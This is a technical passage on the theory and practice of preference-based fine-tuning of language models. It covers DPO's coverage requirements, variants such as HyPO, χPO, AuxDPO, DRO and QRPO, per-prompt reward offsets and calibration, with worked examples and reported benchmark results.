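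On long texts, small differences at each token make the average unreliable. Suppose the log-ratio at each token varies independently and normally with a standard deviation of 0.3, and a response has 300 tokens. The log-ratio of the whole response then has a mean of −13.5 and a standard deviation of 5.2, so the typical ratio is about one in a million. The ratio's expected value is still 1, but this comes mostly from responses with log-ratios near +13.5 or higher, which occur about once in ten million samples. A thousand samples would usually average less than 0.1, even though the policy has changed only modestly.

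The check is more reliable on the opening of a response. The probabilities of all possible openings of a given length also sum to 1, so the expected ratio is again 1. For ten-token openings with the same variation, the average over a thousand samples has a standard error of about 0.04. Ten tokens are often enough to tell a refusal from a compliant answer.

The average ratio can stay near 1 despite catastrophic displacement if the harmful responses were already common. Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with about a quarter of the unsafe prompts before training, and its refusal rate then fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. If every refusal had become 0.45 times as likely and every other answer 2.6 times as likely, the refusal rate would have fallen by that amount while the average ratio stayed at 1. Counting refusals in samples from the trained policy would reveal the change.

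## How much data coverage DPO needs

A loss that doesn't constrain unlabelled responses can still produce a good policy if the data contain nearly every response the policy might generate. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove that DPO needs the stronger of two coverage conditions. The weaker one is enough for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a separate reward model and then trains the policy on its own samples.

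### Global and partial coverage

Both conditions limit how much more probable a policy π can make a response than the reference policy did:

$$\max_{x,y}\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \;\le\; C.$$

Song and colleagues assume that the reference policy generated the responses in the dataset, so the ratio compares how often π produces a response with how often that response appears in the data.

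Under global coverage, the same C holds for every policy in the class. If the class includes policies that always give one fixed response, C must be at least 1/π_ref(y|x) for every response. For three responses with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, C is 10. For texts of 100 tokens, C is at least the number of possible texts, a 470-digit number.

Partial coverage requires the bound only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference, averaged over prompts, is at most ε. Its constant, C_ε, is never larger than C. (*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) adds a version with the divergence in the other direction.) With finitely many responses, C_ε is finite, but Song and colleagues warn that it can be very large. If a policy moves 0.9% of its probability to one text with a reference probability of 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, the KL divergence stays below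 10 nats, but that text becomes about 10⁴⁶⁸ times as probable. Partial coverage therefore helps only if the policy class excludes such policies.

### Policies that fit the data and still fail

In Song and colleagues' construction for DPO, the reference policy produces the responses A and B but never C, and neither does the optimal policy. Now take a policy whose implicit rewards for A and B are both too low by the same small amount s. The difference between the rewards is still correct, so the DPO loss is at its minimum. But the policy gives A and B only $e^{-s/\beta}$ times their correct probabilities and gives the rest to C. With s = 0.01 and β = 0.1, C gets 9.5%. Because the reference policy gives C zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite and the KL-regularized objective is minus infinity.

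The free common multiplier is again the problem, but now under generous assumptions. Earlier counterexamples relied on deterministic preferences or large errors in the implicit reward. Here the true rewards are bounded, and the implicit reward is almost exactly right on every response the reference policy produces. That includes its absolute level, which preference data can't determine.

The infinite penalty depends on a reference probability of exactly zero, which a softmax never gives. Another of their constructions doesn't need a zero probability. One response has reference probability 1/n⁴ and an implicit reward that is too high by n, while all other implicit rewards are correct. The mean squared error under the reference policy is then only 1/n². With n = 10, β = 0.1 and true rewards of zero, the error is 0.01, but the policy produces the overrated response almost every time, even though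 its probability under the reference policy is only 1 in 10,000.

For IPO, the squared-loss relative of DPO, Song and colleagues assume even more, namely that training finds an exact minimizer of the loss with unlimited data. If people prefer A to B at rate p and the reference policy produces each half the time, every minimizer satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{2p-1}{2\beta}.$$

The paper's right-hand side is p/β, which results from counting each pair in only one order, but the argument needs only a fixed ratio. With p = 0.8 and β = 0.1, A must be about 20 times as probable as B. The policies (0.953, 0.047, 0) and (0.095, 0.005, 0.900) both satisfy this, but the second has infinite KL divergence from the reference.

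### Why online RLHF escapes

RLHF computes its KL penalty on samples from the policy being trained. If the policy starts to produce a response that isn't in the dataset, that response appears in the samples and the penalty lowers its probability. DPO's β affects only responses in the dataset, so it does not penalize that response.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model must also be bounded, because an unlimited reward for response C would outweigh any penalty. If no learned reward exceeds R′ in absolute value, the optimized policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 2R′/β, so partial coverage with ε = 2R′/β is enough. If e is the reward's mean squared error under the reference policy, RLHF falls short of the best objective value by at most a constant times $C_\varepsilon\sqrt{e}$. DPO has the same guarantee with the global coverage constant C in place of $C_\varepsilon$.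 In the example with the overrated response, the global coverage constant is 10,000 and e is 0.01, so DPO's bound is about 1,000, which is far too loose to rule out the failure.

RLHF's protection can also be weak. Suppose the reward in that example is capped at 1, so the reward model overrates the rare response by 1 instead of 10. At β = 0.1, the reward multiplies that response's weight by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the optimal policy still gives it 69% of the probability. Song and colleagues conjecture that a KL penalty is too weak to guarantee good performance when the data cover only the optimal policy.

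### Adding the online penalty to DPO

Their hybrid method, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss on the preference data and adds the KL penalty on fresh samples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x))\big].$$

The samples need no labels or reward model, because the penalty uses only the two policies' probabilities. In the earlier example, the reference probabilities are (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and people compare only A and B, choosing B 80% of the time. DPO then permits any policy (m/4, 3m/4, 1−m), where m is the total probability of A and B. A very small λ selects the one closest to the reference, (0.163, 0.490, 0.347). This isn't the true optimum, which gives C only 0.158, but the penalty prevents the policy from collapsing onto rare responses. Giving 90% of the probability to a text with reference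 probability e⁻³⁰⁰ would incur a penalty of about 270 nats.

Song and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. The results are averages over three runs.

| Model | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, HyPO | KL, DPO | KL, HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

With five epochs of training instead of one, HyPO also kept the policy closer to the reference than DPO did. In a test on general chat, both methods were used to train the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. The MT-Bench score was 8.10 before training, 7.75 after DPO and 8.09 after HyPO. HyPO also had a length penalty in this test, which may account for part of its lead. HyPO took 18 hours,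 compared with three for DPO. In summarization, its win rates remained below those of online RLHF.

### A heavier penalty on rare responses

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, replace the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence, which averages the ratio π/π_ref itself instead of its logarithm:

$$\mathcal{C}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

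For the policy that gives 69% to the one-in-10,000 response, the KL divergence is only 5.7 nats, but $\mathcal{C}^\pi$ is over 4,700.

This average measures how much a reward error can grow when the policy moves away from the reference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a reward with mean squared error e under the reference policy has an average error of at most $\sqrt{\mathcal{C}^{\pi} e}$ under π. In the example, e is 0.0001, so the limit is 0.69. The actual average error is also 0.69, because the policy gives probability 0.69 to a response overrated by 1.

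To get a loss on preference pairs, Huang and colleagues combine the two penalties. Their method, χPO, changes one function in DPO. With t = π_θ/π_ref, it uses

$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\text{PO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\phi(t_w)-\beta\phi(t_l)\big), \qquad \phi(t)=t+\log t,$$

and clips the difference inside σ to a fixed range. They keep the logarithm because a pure χ² penalty can give some responses zero probability, and the formula that links reward to policy then fails. For rewards between 0 and R, the optimal policy under KL can make a response up to about e^{R/β} times as probable. Under the mixed penalty the limit is roughly 1 + R/β. At β = 0.1, the overrated response becomes only 8.8 times as probable, so it gets 0.09% of the probability instead of 69%.

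Huang and colleagues prove that, for any comparison policy $\bar\pi$ and a suitable β, χPO's expected reward falls short of that of $\bar\pi$ by at most a constant times

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{C}^{\bar\pi}\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here n is the number of pairs, |Π| is the number of policies in the class and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The bound depends only on how well the data cover $\bar\pi$, whereas DPO's guarantees depend on the worst-covered policy in the class. Huang and colleagues also prove that adding a fine-tuning term to DPO doesn't remove this dependence on the worst-covered policy unless the policy class is convex, and classes of language models are not. The best β depends on $\mathcal{C}^{\bar\pi}$, which is unknown. If β is chosen without it, the bound grows with $\mathcal{C}^{\bar\pi}$ instead of its square root.

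The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, responses sampled from the reference policy and a policy class that contains the optimal policy under the mixed penalty. It also assumes that the implicit rewards βφ(t) of any two responses differ by at most V, including responses no one has judged. The theorem depends heavily on this last assumption, because χPO still cancels a constant for each prompt. In the earlier example, with β = 1 and only A and B compared, the policies (0.313, 0.453, 0.234) and (0.040, 0.096, 0.864) both minimize the loss. The implicit rewards of C and A differ by 6.1 under the second policy, so a V of 3 would exclude it. Clipping applies only to the labelled pairs, so it does not enforce this limit on C.

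### Generalizing to responses outside the data

So far every response has had its own reward and probability. If responses share features, judgements of some give information about others. Song and colleagues show that the data then need to cover only the features. In one simulation, 100 responses had rewards linear in 16 features, and the 10,000 training pairs covered only the first 50 responses. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning made the best response more probable, although it never appeared in the data, while the preferred responses became less probable.

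Song and colleagues used DPO to train a model on half of 500 responses that shared no features, so the training data gave no guidance about the other half. The average probability of the other half rose, even though the rewards of those responses could be arbitrarily bad.

### When the policy class is too small

Sharing too few parameters causes a different failure, which Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, analyse. A policy class can express only certain implicit rewards. If the true reward is not among them, even up to an offset for each prompt, DPO returns the closest one it can express, where "closest" depends on how often the dataset contains each pair. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between responses i and j, DPO minimizes

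$$\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*_{ij}\,\|\,p^{\theta}_{ij}\big),$$

where $p^*_{ij}$ is the true rate at which people prefer i to j and $p^\theta_{ij}$ is the rate the policy implies. When the class can represent the true reward, every term can be zero at once and the counts don't matter. Otherwise they decide which errors DPO accepts.

Their example has three responses with rewards 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. The reference policy is uniform, and the policy has a single parameter θ:

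$$\pi_\theta(A,B,C) \propto (e^{\theta},\; e^{-\theta},\; 1).$$

A and B can't both become more probable relative to C. People prefer A to C, so if nearly all comparisons are between A and C, DPO raises θ. This makes A more probable and B, the best response, less probable. The table shows the exact solutions for β = 1.

| Comparisons in the data | θ | Policy (A, B, C) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
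| None (the reference policy) | 0 | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 1.00 |
| Almost all A with C | 1.00 | (0.665, 0.090, 0.245) | 0.85 |
| Equal numbers of each pair | −0.43 | (0.205, 0.481, 0.314) | 1.17 |
| Almost all A with B | −0.50 | (0.186, 0.506, 0.307) | 1.20 |

If the other two pairs are equally common, the reversal begins once comparisons between A and C make up about 65% of the data. More data in the same proportions doesn't help, and neither does a better optimizer. With the correct rewards, RLHF would give a θ of about −1.0 at this β, for an expected reward of 1.42. RLHF with those rewards can't produce a lower expected reward than the reference policy, because it can always stay at the reference.

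Global coverage holds here with C = 3, and the comparisons can link all three responses, so neither condition is sufficient. This doesn't contradict Song and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem assumes that the implicit reward is accurate on average, and no value of θ makes it so here. Gopalan and colleagues also object that the earlier construction shows only that a bad policy fits the data, not that DPO would return it. Their own example has a single minimizer, so DPO has to return that policy. How often this happens in language models is less clear. They have far fewer parameters than there are possible prompt-response pairs, but a large network may still represent the relevant rewards closely.

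### Auxiliary variables

Gopalan and colleagues' correction, AuxDPO, gives each response an extra number δ(y), which training adds to the implicit reward and discards afterwards. Without a restriction, these numbers could explain all the preferences and leave the policy unchanged. AuxDPO therefore requires

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\delta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) = 0.$$

To first order, a reward that satisfies this equation doesn't affect which policy RLHF would choose. The auxiliary numbers can therefore account for the part of the true reward that doesn't affect the choice among policies in the class.

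In the three-response example, the gradients are 1, −1 and 0, so δ must be the same for A and B. With δ = 1.5 for both and δ = 0 for C, the true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 require βθ = −0.5. If the dataset contains all three pairs, θ = −0.5/β is the only solution, whatever the proportions of the pairs. The first-order argument is accurate when β is large and the policy stays near the reference. At β = 10, this solution is within about 5% of RLHF's, but at β = 1 it is half as large as RLHF's. Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, well below both of these values.

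For language models, AuxDPO learns one auxiliary number for each response in the dataset and replaces the constraint with a penalty estimated from those responses. The theory applies less closely to this version. Gopalan and colleagues expect far fewer responses than parameters, so the responses' gradients are probably linearly independent. If they are, only δ = 0 satisfies the estimated constraint exactly, and AuxDPO then becomes DPO. Any benefit over DPO would have to come from the penalty allowing δ to violate that constraint.

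AuxDPO was tested on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with ten possible answers each. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, which was 25.4% before training.

| Training data | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro questions | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

Separate tests measured how often three models scored the better of two responses higher. AuxDPO usually raised this rate the most, although IPO raised it more for Llama-3.2-1B on MMLU-Pro after training on UltraFeedback. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that DPO's deficit came from a class that was too small.

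### Who competes with whom

The choice of pairs also matters during training. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, analyze one gradient step when each response's log-ratio can change independently. The step raises a response's log-ratio if its true win rate against its competitors in the data is higher than the rate the policy implies. The change is proportional to the gap between the two rates and to how often the response appears. At the start the implied rate is one half, so in the last example A's log-ratio rises if A is paired with C, which it beats 73% of the time, and falls if A is paired with B. Responses outside the data receive no update because the loss doesn't depend on their log-ratios.

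Kim, Bai and colleagues therefore recommend adding better responses to the data. Starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they replaced the preferred responses in UltraFeedback with the model's own best samples, as ranked by a reward model. DPO on the new data beat ordinary DPO in 52.7% of comparisons. A further round, with samples from the improved model, raised this to 58.6%.

### Collecting new comparisons during training

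Online or iterative DPO repeats this process, collecting new judgements of the current policy's responses in each round. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that offline methods need uniform coverage of all prompts and responses. They assume a reward linear in known features and prove finite-sample guarantees for two alternatives: using deliberately conservative reward estimates when the dataset is fixed, and exploring when developers can collect new judgements. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with their iterative DPO reached a 34.8% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

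Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, show that new samples can help even without deliberate exploration. The first batch gives a rough estimate of the target policy. The updated policy is closer to the target, so its samples cover the target better and the next estimate is more accurate. To reach an error of ε in the policy's parameters, offline learning needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons in the worst case. On-policy DPO needs about

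$$\max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

where R limits the distance between the initial and target parameters and C measures how well the initial policy covers the target's features. With C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.01, this is 100 million comparisons offline against 250,000 on-policy, leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors.

The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, a softmax policy that is linear in its features and able to represent the target, and a judge whose choices follow the true preference rates. With a biased judge, the policy converges to the judge's preferences instead. Each batch must also contain at least about C comparisons, so online training still needs extra data once to make up for poor initial coverage. It can't learn much about responses that the initial policy almost never produces.

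Online DPO also needs a fixed reference policy. If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference and solves its problem exactly, K rounds give

$$\pi_K(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{K r(x,y)/\beta},$$

which has the same effect as dividing β by K. In the example with reference probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), B should end with 63% of the probability, but after five such rounds it has 99.8%. Kim, Bai and colleagues prove that their version of online DPO, which updates the reference in this way, converges to the best response in a simple Gaussian model. The variance of the policy shrinks to zero, so it loses all the diversity that the KL penalty was meant to preserve. Xiong and colleagues and Kim, Yun and colleagues keep the initial policy as the reference in every round, so the target stays the same while the data improve.

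## Rewards that cannot be compared across prompts, and losses that restore the offset

More comparisons between responses to one prompt can improve the policy for that prompt, but they can't show how its rewards compare with those for another prompt, because the amount f(x) that cancels from every preference can differ between prompts. These offsets don't affect the optimal policy, but many developers also use the rewards themselves, for instance to filter training data or find questions a model handles badly.

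### Two prompts

Suppose an easy prompt has two responses with true rewards 3 and 2, and a hard prompt has two with true rewards 1 and −1. The reference policy gives each response probability one half, and β = 1. People prefer the better response 73% of the time for the easy prompt and 88% of the time for the hard one. A reward model fits these rates perfectly if its two rewards differ by 1 for the easy prompt and by 2 for the hard one, whatever their level. The reward model in the table happens to put the easy prompt's rewards 2.5 too low. DPO's implicit rewards also fit the rates, but are lower than the true rewards by log Z(x), which is 2.62 for the easy prompt and 0.43 for the hard one.

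| Response | True reward | Reward model | DPO implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, better | 3 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Easy prompt, worse | 2 | −0.5 | −0.62 |
| Hard prompt, better | 1 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Hard prompt, worse | −1 | −1 | −1.43 |

The better response to each prompt scores higher in all three columns. Suppose a developer wants to keep the best two of the four responses as training data. The two responses to the easy prompt have the highest true rewards. But a developer who selected by the reward model or the implicit rewards would discard one of them, with a true reward of 2, and keep a response to the hard prompt with a true reward of 1. Adjusting an acceptance threshold doesn't help, because the better response to the hard prompt scores above both responses to the easy one.

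Averages are misleading too. The true average reward is 2.5 for the easy prompt and 0 for the hard one, so the hard prompt needs more work, but the reward model gives both an average of zero. The average implicit reward over the trained policy's own responses is β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, so it measures how far training has moved the policy. It is 0.11 for the easy prompt and 0.33 for the hard one, so the model appears to handle the hard prompt better. Averages can still compare two models on the same prompts, because each prompt's offset adds equally to both.

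### Whether the offsets contain information

Some applications need only the ranking of responses within a prompt. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) studies how many responses to sample before choosing the best one, and defines a reward model only by how the model orders responses to a fixed prompt.

Scores from real reward models vary in level and spread across prompts. *InfAlign* (2024) used a reward model trained on helpfulness preferences to score 100 responses to each of 10 prompts. The same score could correspond to different ranks among the 100 responses, depending on the prompt. This alone doesn't show that the scores are wrong, because the responses to one prompt may be better than those to another.

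The main test in *Poolwise* pools the responses to 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset with human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, and keeps the 30% that a reward model scores highest. With six open reward models, the kept responses averaged 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection and 3.73 for selection by the ratings themselves. Most of the gap to 3.73 came from how many responses were kept from each prompt. Changing only those counts could have raised the average by 0.36 to 0.48 points, and correcting the order within prompts as well would have added at most 0.055. These are upper limits, since each response had only one rater and no scorer could predict the noise in the ratings.

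*Poolwise* then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve separately generated responses to the same prompt, which preserves every ranking within a prompt. The average rating of the kept responses fell for all six models, so the offsets contained useful information. It fell by 0.15 to 0.33 points for the three models trained on preference pairs, whose loss doesn't determine the offset, and by 0.07 to 0.15 points for the three trained on ratings. The offsets are probably informative because one network scores every prompt. If it learns that accurate, complete answers win comparisons, it will tend to score them highly whatever the prompt.

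It is safer to train the offset directly. For n responses to one prompt, with rewards $r_j$, human ratings $h_j$ and errors $e_j = r_j - h_j$, the squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac1n\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac1n\sum_j (e_j-\bar e)^2 + (\bar r-\bar h)^2 .$$

The first part depends only on differences within the prompt, and the second determines the prompt's average. *Poolwise* trained small reward models with and without the second part. In the larger models, with 1.7 billion parameters, omitting the second part raised accuracy on pairs within a prompt from 75.3% to 76.1% but lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.118 points. Assigning the averages to the wrong prompts lowered the rating by about as much. A developer who chose between these models by pair accuracy, the usual benchmark, would pick the one that selects lower-rated responses.

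These tests used explicit reward models and language-model judges, so they don't show how much information the offsets of DPO's implicit rewards contain. Researchers do pool implicit rewards across prompts, though. To study whether training favours long answers, Matrenok and colleagues plotted the implicit rewards of responses to many test prompts on one graph, leaving out β log Z(x). They measured each response's length, but not its reward, relative to other responses to the same prompt, so some of the scatter for DPO may come from differences in Z(x).

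### Labels that connect prompts

In the example, comparing the better response to the hard prompt with the worse response to the easy one would put all four rewards on one scale. In general, N prompts need at least N − 1 such comparisons that together connect all the prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory does not restrict comparisons to a single prompt. It also shows that if rewards are normally distributed, responses to different prompts differ more in reward on average than responses to the same prompt, which makes the labels more reliable.

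Using such labels assumes that people can judge responses as different as a poem and a tax calculation on the same scale. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) explicitly assumes that human comparisons reflect a single reward function defined over all prompts and responses. DPO can't use these labels without modification because the two prompts' normalizing constants don't cancel.

Another approach is to let labellers reject every response. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) treats rejection as an additional option with a reward of zero, so a positive reward means the response is acceptable and a threshold shared across prompts has a clear meaning. The standard of acceptability still depends on the prompt, so the rewards do not show which of two acceptable responses to different prompts is better.

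In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) use absolute feedback instead. They classified users' follow-up messages to a chatbot by level of satisfaction and trained a model on four of those levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. The model predicts the probability that a response exceeds each level, and the score is the response's expected level. The model was better than conventional reward models at predicting whether users reacted positively across different conversations. In *Poolwise*'s test, however, the responses it selected had an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the other models.

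### Confidence in answers is a separate matter

Calibration in the forecasters' sense means that answers given 70% probability are right 70% of the time. It concerns the policy's probabilities, not the level of its rewards, and preference training can damage it for a different reason than the lost offset. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), base models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and instruction tuning and RLHF make calibration worse even when accuracy improves.

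*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared training methods on the same data with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Ordinary fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. The DPO runs used a β of 0.05 and, for questions with fixed options, took the correct answer as the preferred response and a random wrong answer as the rejected one.

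A calculation shows why DPO would become overconfident in this setting. Suppose that "yes" is correct for 70% of the yes/no questions that the model can't tell apart, and that the reference policy gives both answers equal probability. Optimal fine-tuning on correct answers would give "yes" a probability of 0.7. Under DPO, the implicit rewards should differ by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Dividing by β = 0.05 gives a difference of 17 nats between the log-probabilities, which leaves "no" a probability of about 4 in 100 million. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and the same β would give "yes" a probability of 99.97%. Both distributions are correctly normalized, so knowing Z(x) would not fix the overconfidence. It arises because the objective favors the more likely answer and a small β makes the model choose that answer almost every time.

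The simplest remedy is to correct the model's confidence after training. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) measured confidence from the entropy of a preference-tuned model's tokens on 790 questions. Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve from confidence to accuracy, reduced the expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) from 0.182 to 0.021. But the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, only improved from 0.285 to 0.247, and assigning 50% to every answer would score 0.25. The corrected confidence therefore matched accuracy closely on average but was barely higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

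Other remedies change the training. *TUR-DPO* (2026) gives less weight to uncertain preference pairs and reports lower calibration error and Brier scores than DPO. Adding distracting text to the prompts raised DPO's calibration error by 0.02 but changed TUR-DPO's by at most 0.01. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) compares its method, CALM, with fine-tuning on an objective that includes calibration. It tests four models trained with DPO or RLHF, chosen partly because they were poorly calibrated, so their initial calibration figures do not show how common poor calibration is.

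### The value that log Z(x) measures

The KL-regularized objective, which is expected reward minus a KL penalty, equals β log Z(x) minus β times the policy's divergence from the optimal policy, so its maximum on a prompt is β log Z(x). In the example, the optimal policy's expected reward on the easy prompt is 2.73 and its KL penalty is 0.11, so log Z is 2.62. On the hard prompt, the expected reward is 0.76 and the penalty is 0.33, so log Z is 0.43.

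An implicit reward therefore compares a response with the best value a policy could achieve on the same prompt at the given β. This value lies between the reference policy's average reward, which it approaches as β grows, and the highest available reward, which it approaches as β nears zero. When β is small, it depends mostly on how good the best responses are, and much less on how well the model usually does.

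For example, if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β = 0.05, a question that the reference policy answers correctly 1% of the time has a value of 0.77. The value is 0.965 for a question it answers correctly 50% of the time, and 0.995 for one it answers correctly 90% of the time. These values rank the questions correctly by difficulty, but two questions of very different difficulty can have nearly equal values.

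### A learned constant that estimates accuracy

*Beyond Normalization* found a way to obtain the accuracy itself. Its method, PACED-RL, trains a language model on questions with checkable answers, together with a small network that predicts log Z(x). Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the policy before the current update. For answers sampled from it, the loss is

$$\left(\log Z_\phi(x) + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)^{2}.$$

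Setting the average derivative with respect to $\log Z_\phi(x)$ to zero gives

$$\beta\log Z_\phi(x) = p_{\text{old}}(x) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $p_{\text{old}}(x)$ is the old policy's accuracy on the question. Each update changes the policy only slightly, and the average KL term stayed below 0.004 in the measured run. The network's output times β is therefore nearly equal to the accuracy.

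The network therefore doesn't learn the exact normalizing constant. At 50% accuracy and β = 0.05, the exact constant would give 0.965, but the fitted value is about 0.5. The two would agree only if a single update took the policy to its optimum. The fitted value is informative about accuracy because the policy is still far from that optimum.

At each step of training on mathematics, PACED-RL uses these estimates to choose the 128 questions closest to 50% accuracy, since earlier work found that models learn the most from such questions. It also replays correct answers to questions whose accuracy the network predicted badly. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for two Qwen2.5-Math models. GRPO is a widely used reinforcement-learning method that maximizes reward, and FlowRL is the distribution-matching method that PACED-RL extends. MoPPS and LILO also choose questions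 of intermediate difficulty. MoPPS chooses them using past results, while LILO first generates answers to extra questions.

| Method | Answers generated per step, relative to GRPO | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | 29.1% | 37.2% |
| FlowRL | 1 | 27.1% | 36.5% |
| MoPPS | 1 | 30.4% | 38.6% |
| LILO | 4 | 31.2% | 40.1% |
| PACED-RL | 1 | 32.1% | 40.1% |

The paper also reports relative gains of 29.1% over GRPO and 40.0% over FlowRL on the AIME 2024 competition problems. The paper attributes them to the 7B model in its text, but they match its table's results for the 1.5B model, which scored 10.3% with GRPO, 9.5% with FlowRL and 13.3% with the paper's method.

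Without replay, the 1.5B model averaged 30.2%, which is 3.1 points above FlowRL but slightly below MoPPS, so the learned constant may not select questions better than a record of past results does. Its advantage is speed. Estimating accuracy on all the questions took about a tenth of a second or less, while a training step took five minutes or more. The estimates are fairly rough, and their correlation with observed accuracy was above 0.5 after about the first 20 steps.

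### Learning the value function offline

When the rewards are numbers, a loss can also keep log Z(x) while training on a fixed dataset. Direct reward optimization (DRO), from Richemond and colleagues, learns a function V(x) in place of β log Z(x) and minimizes

$$\frac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(x,y) - V(x) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{2}\right].$$

In reinforcement learning on fresh samples, subtracting any V(x) from the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged. This isn't true of a fixed dataset, so an error in V(x) pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

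With few responses per prompt, the loss no longer has a unique optimum because, as in DPO, the implicit rewards of a prompt's labelled responses can all shift by the same constant without changing the loss. Multiplying the probabilities of these responses by M adds β log M to each implicit reward, and lowering V(x) by the same amount cancels the change. If a prompt has only one response, setting V(x) equal to its reward makes the loss zero even if the policy stays equal to the reference policy. DRO can learn from such data only because V is a network that must fit many prompts at once and can't match each reward separately.

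Richemond and colleagues tested DRO on UltraFeedback with T5 models, using another language model as the judge. The main baseline was KTO, which learns from single responses labeled "good" or "bad" and, they say, assumes the same normalizing constant for every prompt in a batch. DRO won 63.4% of comparisons with KTO with a 770-million-parameter model and 57.5% with a 3-billion-parameter one. In a shorter run, DRO beat the initial model 76.6% of the time, but only 72.1% when it used a single value for the whole batch. Sharing one network between V and the policy lowered the win rate to less than 58%.

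The comparison with KTO has a weakness related to the two-prompt example. Richemond and colleagues labeled a response good for KTO if its reward was above the batch average, so every response to a hard prompt could be labeled bad, including the best one. DRO received the original rewards and could adjust V(x) for each prompt, so its lead may partly reflect KTO's poorer labels.

### Choosing a reward whose constant is known

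Quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO), from Matrenok and colleagues, avoids learning the constant by changing the reward. It replaces the reward of a response with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt whose reward is no higher. If ties are negligible, the quantile of a random response from the reference policy is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the original rewards were. Since Z(x) is the average of exp(reward/β) over the reference policy's responses,

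$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du = \Big[\beta e^{u/\beta}\Big]_0^1 = \beta\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big).$$

The constant is known exactly and is the same for every prompt. Training uses a squared loss, and the target for β times each response's log-ratio is the response's quantile minus β log Z. At β = 0.1, Z is about 2,203 and β log Z is 0.77. A response at quantile 0.77 should therefore keep its reference probability, one at the top should become ten times as probable, and a median response should fall to 7% of its reference probability. The result is close to sampling eleven responses from the reference policy and keeping the best.

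The quantile is still an estimate, and with 20 reference responses its standard error for a median response is about 0.11, or 1.1 nats in the target log-ratio at β = 0.1. This is substantial, but far smaller than the error in a direct estimate of Z would be.

With one reference response per prompt, every quantile is either 0 or 1. At β = 0.003, one of the values tested, the target log-ratio is +5.8 nats for a response that beats the reference and −328 nats for one that loses. Matrenok and colleagues used a single reference response for their main results on Magpie-Air, a dataset of responses from a stronger model. Most of those responses probably beat the reference and so had the same target.

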